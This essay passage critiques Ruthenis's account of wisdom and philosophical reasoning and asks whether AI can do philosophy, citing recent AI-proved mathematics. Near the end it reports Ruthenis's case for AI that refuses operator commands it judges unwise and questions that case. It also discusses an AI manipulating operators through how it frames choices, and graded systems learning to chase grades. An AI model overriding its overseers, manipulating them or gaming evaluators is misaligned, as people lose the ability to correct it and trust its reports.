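Ruthenis mentions that some decision theorists have formalised this kind of reasoning. In *Functional Decision Theory (2017)*, an agent called Fiona receives a blackmail letter and considers what would happen if her way of deciding led her to refuse. The blackmailer would have foreseen her refusal and never written, so she refuses, and blackmailers learn to leave her alone. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory (2015)* describes a more general method, policy selection, in which an agent chooses the best rule for turning observations into actions instead of the best single action. It names the philosopher David Gauthier (1994) as a forerunner.

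These precedents fit Saad's warning in the judges' comments, which AI Impacts published. He already knew many of the entry's interesting ideas from the rationalists, the online community around LessWrong, and thought he would have greatly overestimated its originality without that background. Ruthenis adds the proposal that ordinary good judgement about bedtimes and grudges has the same structure as these decision theories.

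Ruthenis does not call Carol wise, but says she would be if she had committed herself to her policy after working out what would make her an unattractive target. This requirement is hard to reconcile with his view that people can hold wisdom as instinct, without having reasoned it out. A better reason to deny that her temper is wise is that she flies into a rage at everyone, including people who would never have blackmailed her, and a full prediction would include the harm this does her.

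### The doubtful case of inference

For inference, the formula becomes (O → E) → O, where O stands for observations and E for their causes in the world. Someone might observe an offence and infer that the offender hates them. The wise step is to predict what they will observe from then on, including whether the offender will behave like an enemy. Ruthenis admits that parts of his formal account are "fairly shaky" and that this version in particular seems wrong to him.

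He doesn't say why, but one problem is that a belief, unlike an action, may not affect what happens next. The other person's behaviour depends mostly on what they feel, whatever the offended person has concluded. The useful prediction is how often such conclusions are correct, and later behaviour is evidence about that. Ruthenis refers to an "accuracy rate" when he summarises the examples in words, but this is not a value of O. The formula fits better when a belief does affect events, as when someone who feels hated turns cold and provokes the hostility they expected.

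### Wisdom stored as habit

People seldom go through the three steps consciously. Ruthenis thinks they hold most of their wisdom as habits, cultural norms and hunches, because working it out takes a lot of computation. An object-level heuristic inverts one local piece of cause and effect, while judging that heuristic means considering every situation of that kind, or a long personal history, so it makes sense to keep the answer and forget the calculation. For example, a person may feel uneasy about a workplace, then work out that they had noticed subtle signs of trouble that their culture taught them to spot but never explained. The stored rule also need not mention the reasoning it corrects. A firm rule against stealing, for instance, can apply before a person has planned a theft.

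Ruthenis thinks people and societies usually become wise about something only after long experience of it. He argues that this experience is not strictly necessary, because wisdom depends only on facts about the domain, so a reasoner with a good model of the domain and enough computing power could derive the wisdom directly.

The late-night reader is a problem for this claim because p is a fact about the reader, and a perfect model of books, sleep and appointments would not contain it. Deriving p also requires an accurate model of the reasoner, which most people get by watching their own behavior. Ruthenis could include the reasoner in the domain, but "no practical experience needed" would then hold only for someone with a degree of self-knowledge that few people have.

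Rudolf Laine, who won the competition's largest prize, argues that much of wisdom consists of mental qualities shaped by amortised optimisation, which applies the results of past data and computation. He contrasts this with direct optimisation, which solves a problem by searching through alternatives on the spot. A chess player uses direct optimisation when calculating variations and amortised optimisation when recognising a familiar position. According to AI Impacts, Laine's essays persuaded Saad that this distinction explains much of the difference between intelligence and wisdom.

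Laine made a bolder claim in a draft, and Manley disagreed in comments on it. One person makes arrows the traditional way because they know that generations of successful arrow-makers refined the method and that someone working alone is unlikely to do better. Another copies an inherited practice out of superstition. Both rely on stored optimisation, but only the first is wise. Some ideas also survive only because they spread easily, and never benefit the people who hold them. Manley therefore connected wisdom with clear, checkable reasoning about when to trust the past, and told Laine's readers to read another entry, *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, as a counterbalance.

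He thought Ruthenis drew a finer distinction. GPT-1, an early language model, consists entirely of stored optimisation and is not wise. Ruthenis can explain why, since most of what such a system stores is about the world and not about how well a way of reasoning works. Ruthenis's account also allows for wisdom that someone has just worked out. It handles the first arrow-maker well, because "people who redesign arrows from scratch usually make worse ones" is a meta-level heuristic. The second arrow-maker is harder, because the superstition may be the same heuristic in stored form, with its reasons forgotten. Ruthenis's definition would count the rule as wise, but it would not distinguish someone who understands the rule from someone who merely obeys it.

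### Which cases to compare, and when to stop

The second of Ruthenis's three steps requires an appropriate class of similar cases, but he does not say how to find one. The reader might start another chapter 95 per cent of the time across all nights, but only half the time on nights before an early appointment. The first figure implies five hours of reading, while the second implies half an hour. His account of philosophy has the same gap, because it does not explain how to choose the low-level variables.

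Ruthenis also does not say how many levels to go up. He recognises that wise reasoning can be unwise from a higher level, and that people overuse the outside view. The advice can change at every level. For example, an investor may think a share is cheap, then recall that amateurs rarely beat the market, then notice that the market often misprices small companies, then remember that most amateurs who lose money thought they had found an exception. It might be sensible to stop when the next level has a weaker track record than the current one, but that rule is another heuristic, so the same question applies to it.

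*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same division. It describes wisdom as object-level strategies for a problem together with metacognitive strategies for managing them. Managing them means getting the information a strategy needs, choosing between strategies that conflict, and checking that the result is plausible. Ruthenis's formula covers checking the result and, if one compares predictions for several heuristics, choosing between strategies. It leaves out getting information. In one of the paper's examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. No prediction about her own methods would give her that information.

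Their view that people need wisdom for intractable problems is a bigger challenge to Ruthenis. A problem is intractable when values have no common scale, a choice will change the chooser's preferences, or nobody can list the possible outcomes. Ruthenis's wise person predicts y′ and compares it with y, but in an intractable problem there may be no reliable y′, and sometimes no settled y. In another of their examples, a mother persuades her quarrelling children to compromise over money for the sake of their relationship, and most of her work is deciding what matters more. The pacifist's pill is intractable too, since it changes the person who judges the result, and Ruthenis has to judge it by the pacifist's original values.

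### Wisdom and good ends

A careful fraudster seems to meet Ruthenis's definition. He studies how his past schemes went, avoids tricks that work once but attract the police when repeated, and distrusts his own excitement about a big payoff. He predicts very well how his own methods will turn out, and the definition does not depend on what the methods are for.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) reports a consensus that a wise person has knowledge, understanding or justified beliefs about living well. Stephen Grimm, for instance, holds that a wise person knows what is good or important for well-being, where they stand in relation to it, and a strategy for getting it. Ruthenis's definition helps with the strategy, and an honest look at one's track record helps with knowing where one stands. But the definition doesn't help with knowing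 what is good. Cheng-hung Tsai, who treats wisdom as a skill in living well, acknowledges a similar difficulty for his own approach, since people can have a practical skill without being able to deliberate about its purpose.

Philosophers disagree more about whether a wise person must be morally good. Aristotle thought so. Dennis Whitcomb argues that a deeply evil person could be wise, but only if they know how to live well, which the fraudster might not. Ruthenis could reply that working out what is good belongs to ethics, which he treats as philosophical reasoning, so a good adviser would need both of the abilities he defines. That is a reasonable division, but it supports Manley's verdict, in the comments AI Impacts published, that Ruthenis has captured one characteristic thing wise people do, which overlaps only partly with wisdom.

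Johnson and colleagues agree that metacognition "does not exhaust" wisdom, and note that most psychological models also include concern for others and the common good. They suggest the two may be linked, because putting the common good first may be the most effective policy even for a selfish person who deals with the same partners repeatedly or cares about their reputation. A fraudster in a small town who predicted well enough would then give up fraud, but one who cheats strangers and moves on would not have the same reason to stop. Johnson and colleagues leave open whether making AI wiser would counter malicious uses of it or make them worse.

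## Whether AI can do philosophy well

Ruthenis expects sufficiently capable machines to acquire both of the abilities he defines, whether or not anyone tries to teach them. He argues that reasoning takes computation, which every real agent has in limited supply, and that a good ontology saves computation by splitting a problem into separate parts. Finding good ontologies therefore helps an agent achieve more of its goals, whatever they are. He defines philosophical reasoning as the search for such ontologies, so he concludes that any efficient agent with limited computing power will become a competent philosopher about every domain that affects it. He argues more briefly that such an agent will also become wise, because wisdom is another technique for getting plans and inferences right.

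Knowing a useful concept can greatly reduce the number of cases an agent has to consider. Suppose the outcome of a plan depends on 20 yes-or-no facts. Checking every combination means considering 2²⁰ cases, or about a million. If the agent knows a concept that lets it treat the facts as four separate groups of five, it has to consider only 4 × 2⁵ = 128 cases.

But the agent has to do the search first, and Ruthenis himself thinks that deriving an ontology takes more effort than using one. If the search takes effort D and the new concepts save effort s per use, the agent comes out ahead only after D/s uses. It therefore has much more reason to derive new concepts for things it deals with constantly, such as its own hardware or the markets it trades in, than to work on anthropics, which has no known practical use. An agent that can read can also adopt other people's concepts with almost no effort,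 so it might be efficient without ever deriving any.

Part of Ruthenis's conclusion, that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can reason philosophically, also follows from how he defines AGI. The term usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work a person can, but he uses it for a system that can discover new abstractions, such as new fields of science, in any environment that has them, and use them to pursue its goals. Under his definition, a system that can't derive new ontologies is not an AGI, whatever else it can do.

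A weaker claim holds even without the definition. An AI has good reason to become skilled at finding concepts if it keeps meeting unfamiliar domains, cannot borrow concepts for them, and will use the concepts it finds many times. Those conditions are plausible for any system that could open up new sciences unaided, but not for one that only excels within existing sciences. The claim also does not extend to philosophy as a discipline, as Ruthenis partly concedes. Some researchers find new concepts in their own field but have no interest in the world as a whole, and he thinks AGIs could be similar if people trained them in a certain way. He expects all generally intelligent minds to become good philosophers only "in the limit of superintelligence".

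### New proofs and new concepts

In 2024 Ruthenis did not think language models had this ability. He thought they had learned a vast store of existing human concepts and ways to apply them, but could not derive a new H from a given L. They might write graduate-level essays or complete formulaic engineering projects, but they would not be good at any type of philosophical reasoning and could not contribute to it on their own. He was also sceptical of "cyborgism", in which a person steers a language model's brainstorming, because he had not seen it produce useful results. In a March 2025 "bear case" for AI progress, he still expected that no known way of improving these models would be enough to reach AGI.

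Much of this pessimism is out of date, because language models can do original research, sometimes with very little help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of which its models had produced from a single prompt. In November AI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, and the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent months guiding the company's model Claude towards the Riemann proof, so it is the kind of result Ruthenis had not seen from cyborgism.

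He could still answer that none of this is philosophical reasoning in his sense. Mathematicians had stated the Riemann hypothesis more than 160 years earlier, and proving it did not require anyone to decide what number theory is about. The same goes for Lorell's AI-assisted proof about natural latents, since people had already formulated the statement. These results would count against his theory only if the models invented concepts along the way.

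Mathematicians have the clearest answer for a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. It was among OpenAI's October results, and experts have since worked through the proof. Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof needed none and instead revealed hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, who helped develop some of the techniques in the proof, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

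The proof of the full hypothesis is harder to assess because Alpöge released it only as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. After a very early look, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof appears to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry, two highly developed areas of mathematics. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used a program to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields and found that this one ranged most widely, with 29 per cent of the links between its steps joining different fields. That figure is rough because the program relied largely on file names and Zador is not a mathematician.

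All this suggests that the proof combines known mathematics, but nobody yet understands it well enough to rule out new ideas. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide, still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove outright.

One step is particularly hard to classify. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's proof of a related theorem. Stepanov used multiplicity, the number of times an expression equals zero at a point. For example, x² equals zero twice at x = 0. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, because finding one would require something like differentiating them. Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a very long chain of theta lifts, a construction that number theorists already had but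 had not used in this role.

Ruthenis's division between deriving concepts and applying them doesn't clearly cover this. His test would be whether the idea carries over to other problems, and a little early evidence suggests that ideas from AI proofs do. Alpöge's timeline for the proof begins with an argument OpenAI announced on 6 October, so one AI result had contributed to another within six weeks.

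Some critics care more about whether anyone can learn from the ideas than about where they came from. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes Maksym Radziwiłł as saying that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that this proof doesn't provide an answer. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight. The theorem is proved either way, but the complaint points to a weakness in the argument from limited computation. People need compact concepts because they can't hold millions of lines in their heads. A machine that can search through an argument that long has less need of them, so cheaper computation might make AI more capable without making it more philosophical.

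AI has a weaker record at inventing methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, an August 2026 survey of public records, found a similar contrast. Reported vulnerabilities in the security software OpenSSL rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026, but progress on making algorithms more efficient had not clearly sped up. Efficiency is easy to score, so a lack of clear answers can't explain the difference.

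Models also have trouble recognising good ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they could pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for people. In a November rerun, three newer models did no better than guessing. Judging an idea that nobody can quickly check seems to be a different skill from finishing a proof. Neither this test nor Epoch AI's required a new framework, so whether models can form one remains open.

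Ruthenis thought systems that could only apply existing concepts would be tools that probably wouldn't threaten humanity's survival unless people misused them. Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. If Yudkowsky is right, AI could become extremely powerful while remaining bad at philosophy.

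### A competent machine and an unwise command

Ruthenis argues that even an AI that was an excellent philosopher could do terrible harm by faithfully carrying out a foolish command. He is criticizing intent alignment, which means building an AI that does what its operators want when they give it a command. People have explicit preferences, emotions and half-conscious urges, some of which conflict, and no complete list of their values to consult, so what they "want" leaves a lot undecided.

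In his example, the operators have just switched on their first AGI and excitedly tell it to solve world hunger. Any of five responses might count as doing what they meant. The AGI could develop a cheap, nutritious food and drop crates of it from helicopters, as the operators are picturing. It could use aeroplanes instead, as they would have preferred after a moment's thought. It could warn them that such a sudden operation might provoke other governments into rash action, and offer them a chance to stop. It could first teach them new concepts, so that they could understand dangers they had never considered. Or it could ignore the wording and pursue whatever they would value after ideal reflection.

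Greater competence would help the AI carry out whichever interpretation of commands its designers built in, but would not make it switch to a better one. Suppose an AI follows the surface meaning of commands, and someone tells it to earn as much money as possible by any means necessary. It would work out wisely how to obey, but it would not ask whether a wiser person would have given the order. Asking the operator can also make things worse. Left alone, an AI might correctly ignore a strange form of blackmail, but if it first explains the threat to a confused operator, the operator might order it to give in.

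Ruthenis therefore wants AI that puts as much weight as possible on philosophical competence and refuses commands it judges unwise. But designers will build such an AI only if they already see that a sincere command can be badly confused, which itself takes some philosophical competence. He calls this a catch-22 and does not know how to resolve it.

It may be less of a trap than Ruthenis suggests. Designers don't need a theory of human values to make an AI list the likely side effects of a drastic plan and ask for confirmation, as a good builder would before knocking down a wall. That would give an excited operator a chance to reconsider, but it wouldn't stop one who is calmly and confidently wrong. To stop that operator, the AI would have to refuse, which is dangerous if the AI is the one that is confused, because then nobody can overrule it.

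### Ability and disposition

Joe Carlsmith's January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* discusses how to apply familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, a part of philosophy that Ruthenis says little about. People learn what honesty is from ordinary life, for example, but an advanced AI will have to extend the concept to choices that ordinary life never raises. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, wants such an AI to be both able and disposed to do this in ways people would endorse on reflection.

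Carlsmith expects the capability to arrive by default eventually, because an AI that is better than people at everything will also be better at their kind of philosophy. This is true by definition, much like Ruthenis's claim about AGI, and it doesn't establish when the ability will arrive. Carlsmith accepts that timing could matter, since people may want philosophical help from earlier systems. A reader commenting on his essay asks what happens if AI becomes more competent than people in most areas but lags behind in philosophy, and fears that by then it would be too late to stop.

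Carlsmith worries more about disposition. There may be no objectively correct way to extend some concepts, particularly in ethics. Whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments might depend partly on how people happen to develop their moral ideas. People may still care a great deal that an AI develops those ideas the way they would, even if they can't describe how they do it. Teaching an AI philosophy might then be more like bringing it up in a culture than like teaching it mathematics.

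This is a serious challenge to Ruthenis's convergence argument. If the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, an efficient agent could learn human ethics as a set of facts about humans, and might predict people's verdicts on the pigs better than they could themselves. But being efficient gives it no reason to adopt those verdicts. Ruthenis's account of ethics even allows for this, because it confines the "ought" to the choice of data, and another mind could choose different data. At best, his argument shows that advanced AI will understand human philosophy, which doesn't mean it will reason by it.

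Carlsmith doesn't think that every difference of this kind is dangerous. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that it shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives. People survive many philosophical mistakes, and an AI that is unsure can often ask. Manipulation is his main exception. Suppose an AI can tell that its operator will approve a plan described one way and reject the same plan described another way. It can't find out which description is fair by asking, because it would also have to choose how to word the question. The same difficulty affects one of the more attractive options in the world-hunger example, which is to teach the operator new concepts before a decision. The AI's choice of concepts may determine what the operator decides.

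### Grading philosophy without defining it

Carlsmith's practical proposals do not require a definition of philosophy. He would train AI on first-rate examples of people reasoning through hard cases, have the best available judges evaluate the results, and use AI to help evaluate work that people cannot judge alone. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a July 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought by the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog, describes two more ambitious schemes. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is perhaps a 60 per cent chance that the world could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions.

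In the first scheme, human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether they agree with the graders. Developers use the grades to produce better systems, which grade the next generation, and so on. The scheme relies on people's ability to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Many readers can tell that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit's work is very good, though they could not do it themselves.

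How far AI can improve this way depends on how this advantage changes from one generation to the next. If every generation can recognise work one step above its own level, there is no limit. If the advantage halves each time, the gains are 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, so no system gets more than two steps above the human philosophers. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the advantage could run out but would find it a bit surprising if it stopped abruptly. But a gradual decline, such as this halving, would also limit progress. The TASTE scores are also little evidence that current models could serve as graders at all.

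The second scheme comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, and Bentham's Bulldog considers it arguably the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or general ways of forming beliefs. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, and another on simple theories. The developers would see which systems did best on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then ask the winners philosophical questions. In Ruthenis's terms this would be a wise way to do philosophy, because the developers would judge each method of reasoning by its past results.

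It also faces the difficulty of choosing which cases to compare. Two constitutions might lead to the same answer on every checkable question and differ only on whether we owe more to neighbours than to strangers. They would then get identical scores, however many tests the developers ran. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that ethics may require the right starting intuitions, and suggests combining the views of the best systems and trusting them where they agree. But the systems might agree because they learned from the same human writing, which could also explain why neural networks converge on the same concepts.

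If either scheme worked, Ruthenis would be wrong that the lack of a definition is the main obstacle to automating philosophy. His best reply is that graders who can't say what philosophy is may not know what they are rewarding. A grader can easily mistake a fluent survey of positions for insight, or prefer arguments in their own department's style. A system that developers train hard on such grades will learn to produce whatever earns them, and on a ladder it then judges its successors. The reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay similarly traces much of the difficulty to the lack of a good explicit understanding of what philosophy is or should be.

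The reply is weakest at the bottom of the ladder. Universities have graded philosophy students for centuries without agreeing on a definition of philosophy, and people can grade AI the same way until they can no longer follow its arguments. After that, they will need some check other than a grader's impression. Ruthenis's three tests can check proposed ontologies, but not answers to the question about the pigs.
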